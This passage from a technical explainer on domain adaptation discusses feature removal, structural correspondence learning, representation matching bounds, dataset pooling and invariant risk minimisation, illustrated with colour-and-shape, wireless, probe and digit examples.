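In the colour and shape example, removing colour makes both classifiers follow shape, so accuracy is 80% in both directions. The source-referenced drop from A to B shrinks from 45 points to 0, but 15 of those points come from accuracy on A falling from 95% to 80%. A smaller drop therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is better, and researchers who remove features should also report accuracy on the target. Removal can even lower accuracy on the target. It would do so in one of Li's simulations, where the changeable feature was weaker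 in the target than in the source but still predicted better than the stable one.

In the wireless experiment, removing the unshared features lowered single-dataset results only slightly. The same type of classifier, trained and tested on a single dataset with many more features, reached 88.6% on the static data and 90.7% on the moving data, less than a percentage point above the four-feature results. The timing features were useful in the static data, but they added little to what the four features already provided.

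### Removing features that look irrelevant

Without target labels, a person might try to identify the unshared features by their meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three tasks where probes built from sparse autoencoder features had transferred badly. For each task, they built a probe from the eight features that differed most between the classes. One language model described what each feature responded to. A second model, instructed to rank features lower if they were likely to mislead on the shifted data, ordered the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers then removed features, starting with the lowest-ranked.

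Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. The third task did not improve according to the appendix, but the main text gives a rise of 0.077. The first two gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that spurious correlations were not the main reason the probes failed.

In the first of these tasks, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, and the shifted test set consisted of French translations. The top-ranked feature responded to mentions of living rooms, but its AUROC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 in French because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. This feature does not seem spurious, yet it predicts the label much better in one dataset than in the other. The feature with the highest AUROC in French, 0.65, was the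 last-ranked one, which was described as responding to laboratory equipment. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the idea that unshared features cause the drop, and better evidence that a feature's description doesn't reveal whether the feature will transfer.

It also shows that removing the unshared features helps only if the remaining features work in the target dataset. The wireless data had four such features. Here, none of the eight scored above 0.65 on its own in French.

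Reading feature descriptions can still expose a shortcut. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single feature separated human from ChatGPT texts in one collection with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A developer could trim the endings before training, though the researchers did not test whether this improves transfer. They also found the same flaw using ordinary logistic regression.

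### Pivot features

Developers who know which feature a classifier should use can name it in a prompt. Doing so affected fine-tuned text classifiers but barely affected probes. Other methods try to find the shared features automatically from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, applied one such method, structural correspondence learning, to reviews of different types of product. It has four steps:

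1. Choose pivot features, which are words that are common in both datasets and strongly predict the label in the source, such as "excellent" and "terrible".
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier on unlabelled reviews from both datasets to predict from the other words whether the pivot occurs.
3. Compress the weights of all these classifiers into a small number of new features.
4. Train the sentiment classifier on the labelled source reviews, using the new features alongside the original words.

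Suppose "gripping" in book reviews and "sturdy" in blender reviews both tend to appear near "excellent". Both words then increase the value of the same new feature, so a classifier trained on book reviews can also use "sturdy". The method gives the classifier access to some features that work only in the target, rather than removing those that work only in the source.

The first step is weak because it assumes that a pivot means the same thing in both datasets. "Small" may be praise for a phone but a complaint about a hotel room. In the colour and shape example, colour would be the first pivot chosen, because red objects are equally common in A and B and colour is the best predictor of the label in A.

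### Matching the representations

A second approach trains a network so that its internal features have the same distribution in the source and the target, as in the adapted chest X-ray classifiers of Hossain and colleagues. This is meant to remove features specific to one dataset, but it can keep colour, which has the same distribution in A and B. A representation that kept only colour would match perfectly across the two datasets. A classifier using it would have the lowest error on A but do no better than guessing on B.

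Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that matching can force errors when label frequencies differ. Let d_Y be the distance between the label frequencies of the two datasets, and d_Z the distance between the distributions of their internal features. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 to 1. If d_Y is at least as large as d_Z, then

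err_S + err_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Suppose half the source examples are positive but only 10% of the target examples are. If the features match perfectly, the classifier labels the same share of examples positive in both datasets. If it makes no errors on the source, that share is half, so it must be wrong on at least 40% of the target. Zhao and colleagues' general bound gives a minimum target error of only about 7% here, and they note that it is not always the tightest. A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods that match features this way "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ, and proposes matching the features within each class instead.

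Matching can fail even when the label frequencies are equal. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the source is uniform between −1 and 0, with positive labels above −½, and the target is uniform between 1 and 2, with positive labels below 1½. A classifier that labels everything between −½ and 1½ positive is perfect on both. Shifting the source up by 1 and the target down by 1 makes both uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly, but every point then has opposite labels in the two datasets. For any classifier trained on the shifted data, the source and target error rates add up to 100%, so one that is perfect on the source is wrong about the entire target.

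Zhao and colleagues also trained networks of this kind on three digit datasets with different label frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theorem, though overfitting to the source could also contribute. Target accuracy therefore depends on when training stops, and finding the best stopping point requires target labels.

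### Pooling several datasets

A developer with labelled examples from several datasets can train on all of them together. In an equal mixture of A and B, colour matches the label 72.5% of the time and shape 80%, so the classifier relies on shape and scores 80% on both. If A supplies more than two-thirds of the data, colour becomes the better predictor and the classifier relies on it again.

For pooling to work, it therefore has to include a dataset where the unshared feature fails badly enough. Pooling can also create new shortcuts, such as which hospital an X-ray came from in the pooled data of Zech and colleagues. It may not help on a dataset outside the pool, as Azizian and colleagues found with probes.

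### Invariant risk minimisation

Pooling discards the information about which dataset each example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argue that this information shows which features to trust. In the colour and shape example, the meaning of red changes between A and B, while the meaning of round does not. Their method looks for a representation Φ of the inputs such that one classifier w, applied to Φ, is the best possible in every training dataset at once. Since that is hard to compute, they minimise an approximation,

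Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · |∇_w R_e(w · Φ)|²], with the slope ∇_w taken at w = 1

where R_e is the average loss on dataset e, Φ is now the classifier's output and w is a single number that multiplies it. If a different w would suit some dataset better, the slope there is not zero and the penalty grows. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits labelled as either 0–4 or 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape could predict its label at most 75% of the time. They coloured the digits so colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set.

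| Training method | Accuracy on training sets | Accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooling, with colour removed | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Pooling failed because colour predicts the label better than shape in both training sets, so it would still do so however the sets were weighted. Removing colour by hand worked best. It raised test accuracy by 56 points but lowered accuracy on the training sets by 14. Invariant risk minimisation achieved most of that gain without anyone identifying colour as the problem.

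However, the method needs labelled datasets between which the unwanted relation varies, so two random halves of one dataset would not work. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a variant that uses auxiliary information to learn how to divide a single dataset. The condition is also strict. If shape matched the label 80% of the time in A and 75% in B, a method that allowed no variation would reject shape along with colour.

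Later work found more serious problems. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical version can miss the intended features even on very simple problems, and can then do worse on new data than ordinary training. The comparison by Ye and colleagues is consistent with this, since the method succeeded on coloured digits but not on photographs. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives one reason why success in training may not carry over to new data. It constructs a classifier that agrees with the ideal one on nearly all the training data, so the penalty is close to zero, but behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier everywhere else. If the target lies far enough from the training datasets, the classifier behaves like an ordinarily trained one on nearly all of the target's examples.
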